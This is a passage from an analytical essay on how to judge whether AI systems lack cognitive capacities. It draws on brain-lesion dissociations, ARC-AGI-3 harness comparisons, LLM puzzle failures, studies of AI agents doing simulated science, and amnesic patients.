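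Repeated failures make up for a weak test only to the extent that they are independent. If ten failures were fully independent, the chance that the component is absent would rise from 76% to above 99.99%. But suppose the 30% is the chance that the harness leaves out something all ten puzzles require, such as a record of earlier moves. A system with the component will then fail either all ten puzzles or none. If systems without it also fail all ten or none, ten failures leave the estimate at 76%, the same as after one failure. One more failure under a different harness with unrelated faults would raise it to 91%. Real cases lie somewhere in between, but twenty puzzles that a model failed in one chat window are much weaker evidence than twenty independent failures.

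### Dissociations

Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, call it a single dissociation when a patient loses one ability but keeps another. They often face the objection that the patient failed one task only because it was harder. Suppose learning new facts takes 60 units of some general mental resource and repeating a string of digits takes 40. A patient left with 50 units after brain damage could still repeat the digits but could not learn the facts, even though both tasks draw on the same resource.

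A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern. Henry Molaison, who had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, could repeat a string of digits but kept almost no new memories. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice later studied a man known as K.F., who could reliably repeat only one or two spoken digits yet learned lists of words normally. If both tasks drew on one resource in the proportions above, no amount of damage could produce K.F.'s pattern, so the two patients together rule out that explanation. The two abilities may still have something in common, since each patient may have lost only the part that the other kept.

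Arguments about machines often have the form of a single dissociation. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that language models scored above 90% on many subjects in MMLU, an exam-style test, but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. It concludes that broad knowledge and fluid reasoning are "orthogonal" challenges. But the puzzles may just be harder. A gap between two averages also can't show that the two are orthogonal in the statistical sense, which would mean that a model's score on one test doesn't help predict its score on the other.

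The search program that Rudakov and colleagues wrote shows roughly the opposite pattern. It has no information about history or chemistry and could not take an exam, but it beat the language models at the preview games. This is a kind of double dissociation, but a weak one. Neuropsychologists assume that their patients' brains were organised in much the same way before the damage, whereas a search program and a language model have no common design. The comparison therefore shows that a system can have knowledge without succeeding at these games, and the reverse, but not that a language model has a separate part for each. A closer counterpart to the two patients would be one model that researchers impair in two different ways, for example by disabling parts of the network or by withholding parts of the harness.

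### When success hides an absence

The opposite mistake is to infer from a system's success that it has a particular component. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. Questioners who had worked out the answer themselves tensed slightly, without realising it, when Hans began tapping and relaxed when he reached the right number, and he stopped when they relaxed.

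In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme case, a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Whatever the user types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person, yet Block held that all the intelligence belonged to the programmers. The machine is impossible in practice, because if a user could say any of 1,000 things at each of 20 turns, it would have to store 10⁶⁰ conversations. If components are what a system can do, the machine does have the ability to converse, but only for an hour, and a tester with more time would discover the limit.

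Success on a huge and varied range of new problems is good evidence that a system does more than look things up, because no real system could store all the answers. Success on a fixed benchmark is weaker evidence, because a developer can prepare the system for much of it in advance. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with its first two sets of puzzles, which code colours as numbers. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt neither explained the code nor named the benchmark. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the training data included many such puzzles.

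Given the figures in the table, 350 systems with the component and 25 without it would pass the ordinary test, so passing lowers the chance that a system lacks the component from 50% to 7%. If training on similar puzzles lets half of the systems without the component pass, passing lowers that chance only to 42%.

People are used to judging other people, whose performance is a more reliable clue to their abilities than a machine's is. Mercier (2026) reports experiments in which participants accurately predicted another person's performance at arithmetic, in a way consistent with a rational Bayesian model. *Performance and Competence*, a blog post, relays the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that judging machines in the same way fails. A person who can do one sophisticated task can usually do many others, but a machine that does it may have no such general competence.

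### The puzzle failures of early 2025

The April 2025 post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, on the forum LessWrong, drew conclusions about missing "core competencies" from a collection of simple failures. In one puzzle, the model had to slide six pieces around a three-by-three board into a given arrangement in as few moves as possible. The pieces must move at least 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 squares, so no solution can be shorter than 15 moves, and a 15-move solution exists. Five models from different companies made illegal moves or gave long solutions as the shortest. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum.

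The post contains evidence that something else explains this failure. When its author first asked Claude how to approach such puzzles in general, and only then gave it the board, Claude wrote a program that found the 15-move solution. In the comments, readers reported that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models had solved the puzzle by writing a search program, and that o4-mini had solved it too, probably in the same way. These results refute the claim that models cannot solve sliding puzzles, but not the claim that they cannot keep track of the pieces in plain text, because a program did the tracking.

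Another reader tried the puzzle without drawing, copying or erasing anything, and so unintentionally ran one of Firestone's fair comparisons. Before reaching 15 moves, the reader repeatedly lost track of the pieces and once confused the current position with the target. Someone else pointed out that the conditions still differed, because a human sees the board in two dimensions while a model receives a single line of tokens.

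The post's author wrote that if future models passed all these tests, it would be no evidence at all that they were closer to AGI. This makes sense for the puzzles in the post, because once a test is public, developers can train on it, and a system without the general ability becomes almost as likely to pass as one with it. Testing for the ability then requires new puzzles of the same kind. After the discussion, the author's confidence that models trained to reason at length would not fix the problem fell from about 70% to 30% at most.

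Results for the other failures in the collection were mixed. Several models could not keep to one question at a time, but GPT-4.5 did so in a single brief trial. One reader found that newer models were worse at chess. o4-mini blundered into checkmate within six moves and o3 after sixteen, while the older GPT-4o played 24 decent moves before it lost track of the pieces. Nobody in the discussion retested the tic-tac-toe games that o1 kept losing in the same way, or the story in which a character left an item in a closet with her jacket and later touched it in her pocket.

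*What LLMs lack*, another forum post, attributes failures of planning, memory, learning and self-control to a single cause, models' inability to integrate information as people do when they are conscious of it. A commenter objected that short-term memory and learning may not need conscious attention, and that a weakness that keeps shrinking need not be a difference in kind. A single cause would explain why the failures occur together, but so would other features the models share, such as fixed weights, similar training or a plain chat window.

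The best-known argument of this type comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They gave models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero, even when the prompt included a procedure for solving the puzzle.

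A system's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse as discs are added even if the system has no missing component. A tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. A system that makes each move correctly 99% of the time at both sizes, with independent errors, would complete five discs in 73% of attempts and ten discs in about one attempt in 29,000.

Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that long answers ran into output limits and that some of the puzzles had no solution. The Apple team had asked models to get six or more pairs of people across a river in a three-person boat, which the puzzle's rules make impossible, and had marked them wrong. Another reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that models did well on the solvable river puzzles but still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of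 about eight discs. Faulty testing therefore explained all of the failure on the river puzzles but only part of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi.

### ARC-AGI-3 from 0.50% to 99.9%

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then examined 160 replays and reasoning traces (the text a model produces while working towards an answer). In the most common failure, a model correctly described what an action did but never used this to work out a rule for the whole game. In one game, Opus had noted by the sixth step that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined them to paint the target pattern. Both models also mistook games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout.

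Sometimes a model won a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while its reasoning wrongly described a click as teleporting the character. The mistake didn't prevent it from winning that level, but on the second, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, Opus kept the same theory and made no progress. If the test had stopped after one level, Opus would have seemed to understand the game.

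Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when it was false, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. This resembles a double dissociation between proposing ideas and acting on them, but the evidence is weak because neither model could play the games well, and the GPT-5.5 traces came from a special mode that prompted it to explain its interpretations more explicitly.

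In July 2026, OpenAI argued that the harness could instead explain such failures. The harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only the record of moves and some brief notes, and it dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. However, OpenAI was defending its own product, and the public games are easier than the private ones. It published no such comparison for GPT-5.5 or Opus, so nobody can say how much of the pattern in the traces came from the harness.

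*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, gives the clearest comparison, between two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize ran both on semi-private games, which are not published, and varied how much reasoning the model did.

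| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 17.5%, but the same model at the same effort scored 98.0% with its reasoning preserved. The 80-point gap therefore can't be due to an inability to explore or plan, although the lower score alone might have suggested that. Oddly, the model did better on the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Without private reasoning, it may have put more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness kept.

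These figures don't show that the models of March 2026 had the same hidden abilities. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, a fair comparison between generations uses the same harness, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That improvement came from the model, while the further rise to 99.9% came from the harness.

A harness can also solve the task itself. ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, a small version of Block's machine. A handcrafted harness that falls between the two extremes raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Its designers may have supplied part of the understanding that the first game tests, so the higher score doesn't show that the model had that understanding.

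Keeping a model's reasoning adds no information about the games, and human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, but it does supply memory. ARC Prize still reports the standard harness because it thinks a future AGI should be able to decide what to write down. Astra's lower score with that harness may therefore reveal a real weakness in choosing what to record for later use, which is much narrower than an inability to explore or plan.

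With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. It does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. The result is strong evidence that this model, with this harness, has the four components over that range of tasks.

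### What makes a claim of absence credible

Most of the mistakes in these cases were avoidable. A researcher who wants to show that a system lacks a component can do several things to exclude other explanations:

- Try to pass the test without the component, for example with a simple search program, or show by argument that nobody could.
- Give the system a second task with the same format, length and tools that doesn't need the component. If it fails that too, the format may be to blame.
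- Use more than one harness, including the settings that the developer recommends, and publish all the scores.
- Let people take the test under the machine's conditions, and report how many fail.
- Write new versions of the test after publishing it.
- Supply the component and nothing else. If the system then succeeds, and equally generous help of another kind makes no difference, the component was probably what it lacked.
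- Name the model, the harness and the range of tasks, since the claim may be false for any other combination.

The zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for storing new memories is good evidence of a missing capacity by these standards, if it refers to the model alone. As with the two lights, no system can do the task reliably without some record of what happened earlier. The model can answer questions about a conversation while the text is in its context, so the wording of the questions isn't the problem. Giving it notes from yesterday's conversation is enough to restore the ability. The gap can also be inferred without the test, because a model with fixed weights carries nothing over between conversations by itself.

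## What AI systems' scientific work shows about missing capacities

Scientific work tests more of the capacities that expert scientists use than puzzles and games do, because the investigator has to collect evidence, decide what it means and judge when there is enough. Researchers have given such work to agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act repeatedly, such as by running a measurement, reading the result and choosing the next one.

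### Eight kinds of laboratory work

In April 2026, Ríos-García and colleagues reported more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific domains. In four domains, the agents had to carry out known procedures: simulating molecules, building a computer model of a catalyst's surface, training a program to predict a property of materials, and operating a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine tip. In a fifth, they had to plan how to make a molecule from chemicals they could buy. In the other three, they had to form hypotheses about something hidden, such as the structure of an unknown molecule.

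In one hypothesis-driven task, the agent has to identify the metal ions in a solution at a simulated chemistry bench. It can add reagents, filter, measure acidity or test a sample in a flame, and the simulator uses thermodynamic data to calculate the result. The sample is small, so a wasteful test leaves less for the next one. In another task, the agent works out how a hidden network of resistors is wired by measuring the resistance between pairs of points. This second task requires reasoning but very little scientific knowledge.

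The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two simple harnesses. In ReAct, the model writes its thoughts and tool requests in one stream of text. In tool calling, it sends its requests through a structured interface. The table gives average scores in per cent for some of the tasks, with ReAct first and tool calling second.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
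|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst surface | 100 / 100 | 87 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Microscope, full instructions | 100 / 100 | 60 / 20 | 0 / 20 |
| Microscope, third of four levels | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Planning a synthesis, simple molecules | 85 / 88 | 75 / 85 | 5 / 78 |
| Planning a synthesis, complex molecules | 38 / 38 | 18 / 12 | 0 / 3 |
| Resistor network | 73 / 73 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 47 |
| Metal ions, 3 to 5 candidates | 60 / 56 | 6 / 6 | 16 / 16 |
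| Metal ions, 15 or more candidates | 28 / 22 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| Unknown molecule, harder version | 39 / 23 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 7 |

Ríos-García and colleagues emphasise that agents did well on guided procedures and poorly on tasks that needed hypotheses, but the results don't divide that cleanly. Every model failed completely at the third level of the microscope task, even though operating a microscope counts as a procedure, and Claude worked out most of the resistor networks, which needed hypotheses.

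### How much depends on the model

To find out why some agents did better, the researchers also gave the models multiple-choice questions about each domain, some testing knowledge and some reasoning. They estimated each model's ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak respondents. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit better has a 73% chance.

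They then predicted success on the full tasks from these abilities, the domain and its difficulty, the harness, and how detailed the tools' instructions were. The abstract attributes 41.4% of the explained variance (the part of the differences in success that the prediction captures) to the base model, meaning the language model without its harness. The body of the paper attributes the same 41.4% to measured reasoning ability. An appendix attributes 45.2% to knowledge and reasoning ability together, which it calls model identity.

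These descriptions mean different things. The researchers estimated reasoning ability separately for each model in each domain, so it also varies within a single model. With only three models, any other advantage that accompanied high reasoning scores, such as more training in tool use, would look like an effect of reasoning.

The harness accounted for just 1.5%, and Ríos-García and colleagues conclude from this that better harnesses alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning. Their own scores give a reason for caution, because GPT-OSS-120B scored 0 at building catalyst surfaces in ReAct and 100 with tool calling. It produced malformed output in 41% of its runs, and a missing tag can spoil a ReAct request. None of the eight statistical models the researchers compared let the harness's effect vary between language models, so they could not represent this difference directly. The 1.5% is also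 an average for two basic harnesses, so it is weak evidence about elaborate ones. A change of harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 80 points.

### Turning an agent's work into a graph

The second half of the study looked at how the agents reached their answers. A trace is the complete record of a run, including what the model wrote, which tools it used and what they returned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a sample of the ReAct traces in overlapping windows of 20 messages and labelled the hypotheses, tests, pieces of evidence, judgments and commitments to an answer. In a second pass it connected these into graphs by drawing arrows: from a hypothesis to a test of it, from the test to the evidence it produced, from the evidence to any judgment or hypothesis it informed, and from an old hypothesis to its revision. Software then searched the graphs for predefined patterns.

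In one of the published traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to identify an unknown molecule. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum, which showed six hydrogen atoms at a position where the experimental spectrum showed three. Claude wrote that the compound was therefore not the isopropyl ester, but two messages later it attributed the mismatch to the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer. In the graph, an arrow marked as a contradiction points to the hypothesis, but no arrow leads from the hypothesis to a revised one.

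In another trace, the agent asked for a list of molecules with the right formula and received 20, including the correct one. It then guessed structures one by one without using the list. The list has no outgoing arrow, so the software counts it as ignored evidence.

The table shows how many traces contained each of five patterns.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
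|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence collected but never used | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis with no test | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief revised in the whole trace | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A belief revised after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| One hypothesis tested in several independent ways | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The patterns changed little with the type of work. Agents ignored some evidence in 82% of traces when following a procedure, 66% when planning a synthesis and 60% when testing hypotheses. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents reason the same way whatever the problem demands, and that this is adequate for following a procedure but not for scientific inquiry.

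### Why the percentages need care

A trace counts towards the finding that "evidence is ignored in 68% of traces" if the agent left even one result unused, so the finding doesn't show that agents ignored most of what they found. An agent that overlooked one result in ten, at random, would overlook at least one in 69% of runs with eleven results. Most runs were longer than that, with averages of 15 to 39 messages from the agent, depending on the domain.

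The labelling rules also treat every message from a tool as evidence, apparently even a notice that a file has been saved. A sensible agent ignores many of these messages, which may be why agents following procedures had the highest rate of unused evidence. This is also consistent with Claude solving the most tasks despite leaving evidence unused in more of its traces than the other models did. The other patterns look more like real weaknesses. Claude revised beliefs after contrary evidence about twice as often as GPT-4o and three times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, though three models are too few to establish a connection between revising beliefs and solving tasks.

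Most of the failures in the graphs are missing arrows, so the figures depend on how thoroughly Claude drew the arrows. Claude was instructed to leave out an arrow if it was uncertain and to support each one with a quotation. Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels, slightly more often than they agreed with one another. This is good evidence that the labels were right, but weaker evidence that Claude included every arrow it should have, because the experts seem to have spent most of their effort judging the labels it had supplied.

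Some of the paper's rates are also inconsistent. In the text of one appendix, Claude and GPT-4o revised a belief after contrary evidence in 4% and 1% of traces, but in the same appendix's table the rates are 41% and 21%. The table is probably correct, since its rates are close to the overall figure of 26%.

An agent may also use evidence without writing that it has done so. In the resistor task, Claude found 73% of the networks. An agent can hardly guess the layout and values of six or more resistors, so Claude's measurements must have influenced its answers, whatever arrows its traces contained. In the ester trace, an agent noted contrary evidence but did not act on it. Together these results suggest that Claude can weigh evidence but does so unreliably.

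Ríos-García and colleagues write that the agents do not adapt their reasoning "as a human practitioner would", but they didn't ask any practitioners to do the tasks, so there is no human baseline. Children and educated adults also cling to poor hypotheses, and laboratory meetings exist partly to catch such errors. If chemists thought aloud while doing the same simulated lab tasks, and the same software searched graphs of what they said, it might find unused results and untested hypotheses there too. One of the paper's examples of an untested claim would worry few chemists. The agent inferred some chemical groups from one spectrum and then requested a mass spectrum, which would have narrowed down the possible structures.

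Some of the failures could come from the test conditions. Agents had 20 to 40 model calls per task and started every task afresh. If a run grew too long for the context window, the harness cut earlier tool messages to 100 characters, which could delete evidence that the agent later seemed to ignore. In the two domains with the most specialised chemistry, planning syntheses and identifying molecules, two of the three models lacked the necessary knowledge. As with the children and the BigTrak tank, missing knowledge may explain some of what looks like poor reasoning.

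The models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two from 2025, and several generations have followed. On ARC-AGI-3, newer models did far better within six months, even on the standard harness. The rates in the table describe only these three models, and newer ones could handle evidence better or worse.

### Giving agents the first steps of a solution

If an agent fails because it starts badly, a good start should help. Ríos-García and colleagues tested this on tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time. They replayed part of a successful run, either its first one or two steps or all but its last one or two, and let a new run continue from there. The replay ran the tools again, so the new run began in the situation the old one had created.

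Giving agents one or two good steps was enough to raise their success rate at training a program to predict material properties. At identifying ions or molecules and planning syntheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Replaying nearly all of a failed run cut success at identifying ions and molecules to 12% or less, while success on the property task stayed at 40% or more.

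The researchers take this as a sign that the fault lies in the model, because even this much help did not repair its reasoning. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. The first steps of identifying an ion may be listing the reagents and measuring the acidity, which almost any agent would do anyway, so they bring the answer no closer. In a task with a fixed procedure, by contrast, the first steps may determine the rest. The failed runs are more informative, since an agent that could recognise a wrong turn should have recovered from some of them. But the replay had already used up part of the ion sample, which may have left too little for a new series of tests.

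According to the abstract, the flawed patterns of reasoning persist even with a nearly complete solution. But the results for this experiment are success rates, which did improve at that point.

Ríos-García and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would succeed in every one of several attempts. For identifying ions and molecules, this rate fell below 5% within four to six attempts. A drop this large is expected when success rates are middling. An agent that succeeds half the time, independently on each attempt, succeeds five times in a row only 3% of the time. The same figures show that an agent that fails a task may solve it on the next attempt. If the agent simply lacked a capacity the task requires, it would not succeed intermittently, except by lucky guesses.

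### Writing beliefs down

Researchers can also learn what agents lack by supplying it. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe EpiCompass, a harness that keeps an explicit record of an agent's hypotheses. They say they built it partly because Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents neglected evidence and rarely revised their beliefs.

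The record is a tree of hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a degree of belief and a label for every experiment, showing whether the result supports it, conflicts with it or has no bearing on it. Suppose two bodies attract each other with a force of 8 units at a distance of 1 and 1 unit at a distance of 2. An inverse-square law that fits the first measurement predicts 2 units for the second, so the harness marks a conflict. An inverse-cube law fits both. The agent can add the second law as a revision of the first, and the tree records which conflict the revision resolved and whether it created new ones.

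After each experiment, the harness checks every hypothesis against all the results so far, and the model updates its degrees of belief. When the agent proposes something new, the model writes four candidates and picks the most promising. Before finishing, the agent has to compare its answer with the whole tree, and can then change the answer or run more experiments.

Yu and colleagues compared this harness with plain ReAct under the same limits on experiments. In NewtonBench, agents must discover physical laws that the designers altered, so remembering the textbook versions doesn't help. In ActiveSciBench-Chem, they look for the formula for the speed of an enzyme reaction. The table gives the percentage of laws the agents found.

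| Model | NewtonBench, ReAct | NewtonBench, EpiCompass | Enzymes, ReAct | Enzymes, EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 60.9 | 64.2 | 79.0 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7 | 53.0 | 87.7 | 90.1 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5 | 72.1 | 69.1 | 85.2 |

The record of beliefs accounts for only part of the gain. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, switching off just the belief updates lowered the score on enzymes by 11.1 points, which is most of the gain there. It lowered the score on NewtonBench by only 3.2 points, and proposing several candidates mattered more there. On NewtonBench's simplest problems, the agent did slightly better without the updates.

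Yu and colleagues also counted errors in 243 NewtonBench runs with the same model. The agent failed to revise a belief despite recognising conflicting evidence in 15.7% of runs with ReAct and 9.5% with EpiCompass, or about 38 and 23 runs. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. Failing to revise was therefore a real weakness of this small model, but the agent more often made claims that its own data did not support, in 25.1% of runs with ReAct and 19.8% with EpiCompass.

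The gains count against the view that harnesses cannot improve how agents handle evidence. The harness controlled when the model reassessed its hypotheses and kept the results in order, but the same language model still assigned the degrees of belief. If the model had been unable to weigh evidence, prompting it to do so more often should not have helped. The model therefore had some of this capacity but did not use it consistently until the harness prompted it to.

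A harness called Popper, which forces agents to try to refute their hypotheses, had less consistent effects. In tests by Yu and colleagues, it raised Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score on enzymes from 64.2% to 75.3% but lowered Gemini-3.7-Flash's from 87.7% to 70.4%. A procedure that supplies what one model lacks may hinder a model that was already doing well.

### Knowing so much and discovering nothing

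Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has asked why language models trained on so much human knowledge haven't made discoveries by connecting it. The reasoning is that a person who had memorised even a fraction of the medical literature would notice that a treatment for one disease might work for another, so if a model trained on far more makes no such connections, it must lack something the person has.

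Some historical evidence supports the idea that discoveries are waiting in the literature. King describes how Don Swanson, in 1986, combined research on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow in the cold. No publication had directly connected fish oil with the syndrome, but the separate findings suggested a link. King says such hypotheses stay hidden because nobody can read all the relevant papers. A language model has come much closer to reading them all than any person has.

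But a model can know two facts without ever considering them together. Ten thousand topics make about 50 million pairs, and few of those pairs lead to a discovery. Swanson went looking for connections, but a language model only responds to requests, and most requests don't ask for a new hypothesis. A fair test of Patel's question would have a model search many pairs and pick out promising ones for researchers to follow up. Until such searches are common, the lack of discoveries may only mean that few people have asked models for them.

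Patel's premise is also about machines at a particular time, and one confirmed discovery by a language model would make it false for that model. Other kinds of machines have a longer record of discovery. King says that Adam, a robot scientist from King's own project, was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself. Adam, which studied yeast genetics, stored its background knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots, and updated the probability of each hypothesis based on the results.

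Adam made its discoveries with almost no knowledge outside its field. Its designers had built in the whole cycle of hypothesis, test and revision, including a record of beliefs much like the one in EpiCompass. Language models have broad knowledge, but nothing in their design enforces that cycle. King argues that machines can already do each component of science and that the unsolved problem is integrating them. On that view, language models could already have the capacities they need but lack the right way of combining them, which a list of components would not reveal.

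Some AI systems also contribute to science without going through the cycle. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the structures of proteins from their sequences, and a public database holds its predictions for more than 200 million proteins. As King points out, people chose the problem, the data and the measure of success. AlphaFold's value to biologists is therefore poor evidence that it can propose or test explanations.

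When a language model produces something new, what that shows about its capacities depends on the field. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can confirm a new theorem regardless of how the model came up with it. Such a theorem would refute the claim that the model discovers nothing, and would show that it can generate and check ideas in at least one area. It would be little evidence that the model can judge noisy measurements, because a proof has none. Credit is harder to assign in experimental science, because the model may have received the question, unpublished data or a promising lead from people who had already done much of the work, just as BACON received the distances and periods of the planets.

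AI agents have so far had mixed results on real, open-ended research questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original papers' researchers rejected both results. Yu and colleagues cite this work as a sign that agents stick to their first hypothesis when the evidence suggests alternatives. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, because an agent whose work was accepted half the time would still have both results rejected in a quarter of such studies. But they do show that writing and running the code for an investigation can be easier for agents than the rest of the research.

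### Absent, unreliable or untested

The studies of human scientists yielded eight candidate capacities. For each one, the table lists whether these agents' work shows that it is absent, shows that it is unreliable, or shows neither.

| Capacity | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Neither | People set the questions in all these studies |
| Generating hypotheses | Unreliable | Agents formed hypotheses from evidence in 65% of traces, but proposing several candidates helped |
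| Designing tests | Unreliable | Claude identified the ions in up to 60% of the easier samples, but 53% of all traces left a hypothesis untested |
| Weighing evidence | Unreliable | Claude found most resistor networks, but submitted an ester that its own simulation contradicted |
| Revising beliefs | Unreliable | Agents revised after contrary evidence in 26% of traces, and failed to revise less often with EpiCompass |
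| Building models and analogies | Neither | No study tested it separately |
| Monitoring one's own reasoning | Unreliable | Agents sometimes noticed a mistake and kept the answer; a final check against the record helped |
| Taking criticism | Neither | The agents worked without colleagues |

The most important gap in this evidence concerns model building. In NewtonBench, as in BACON's task, the goal is to find a formula that fits the data, and in the ion task agents receive a list of the possible ions. Neither task requires a new concept of the kind Maxwell or the laboratory studying hamsters needed. King thinks no one has yet solved the problem of how a machine could invent concepts its designers had not specified.

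GPT-4o's score of zero on the resistor networks, in both harnesses, comes closest to showing that a capacity is missing. The task needs little outside knowledge, and Claude's success shows that the tools were adequate. But GPT-4o completed about a quarter of the smaller steps the researchers divided the task into. It may have lacked a way to combine the steps, or it may have made a mistake somewhere in nearly every long calculation, and either would produce a score of zero.

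## Whether an incomplete set of components can be enough

The agents that Ríos-García and colleagues tested weighed evidence unreliably but still solved many of their problems, so a weak component does not necessarily prevent a system from succeeding. A missing component is a harder case. The most direct evidence of which capacities a mind can do without comes from people who have lost one almost completely and kept most of the others.

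### People with a severe gap

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., was 27 when epilepsy surgery removed most of his hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe of the brain. Afterwards, he forgot nearly every new experience within about a minute of turning his attention to something else. In 1955 he scored 112 on an IQ test, compared with 104 before the operation, but only 67 on a memory scale that also has an average of 100. He could reason and hold a conversation, but he could not say what he had done that morning, recognise doctors he had met many times or live on his own.

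An intelligence test takes an hour or two and requires remembering almost nothing from the day before. H.M.'s IQ shows how well a person can think without forming new memories. It also shows that a respected test of general ability can miss a deficit that makes independent living impossible.

H.M. could still learn some things. Over three days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he had no memory of having practised. Pishdadian (2024) reports that he could also draw the basic floor plan of a house he had lived in after the operation. She adds that people with this kind of damage tend to have trouble with long routes and tasks that need precision.

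Creative ability can survive amnesia too. Time's *The Muse of Memory* describes an artist with amnesia who makes complex drawings full of visual puns, but who greets a visitor as if for the first time after the visitor leaves the room for a moment. But such people's knowledge goes out of date. E.P., a patient in National Geographic's *He remembers nothing. She remembers everything*, lost his memories from about 1960 onward and could form no new ones. He thought petrol cost less than a dollar a gallon and did not know about the moon landing.

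Amnesic patients show that reasoning can survive memory loss, and one clear case is enough to refute the claim that human reasoning needs new long-term memories. These patients can't show how often reasoning survives, however. The MSD Manuals, a medical reference work, define amnesia as an impairment of memory and not of reasoning, attention or language, so a patient who had lost both memory and reasoning would get a different diagnosis.

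H.M. had 27 years of normal memory behind him, and he may have relied on what he learned then. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues reported on three young people whose hippocampus was damaged much earlier in life, one at birth, one by the age of four and one at nine. They could not reliably remember the events of their day or find their way around familiar places. Yet all three attended mainstream schools, learned to read and write, and had a low average to average knowledge of facts. People can therefore learn facts without remembering the occasions on which they learned them. A single item such as "storing new memories" on a list of components covers memory for events, facts and skills, and brain damage can impair one of these while largely sparing another.

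People can lose much of their language and still reason. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain who had severe difficulty with grammar, which can leave a person unable to tell "the dog chased the boy" from "the boy chased the dog". The men could still do subtractions where order matters too, such as 12 − 5 and 5 − 12, and could work out expressions with brackets. Evelina Fedorenko and Varley reviewed further cases in 2016, including people with almost no ability to speak or understand speech who could solve logic problems and work out what someone else was thinking. But these patients had used language for decades before their strokes, so their cases don't show that a mind could develop such abilities without it.

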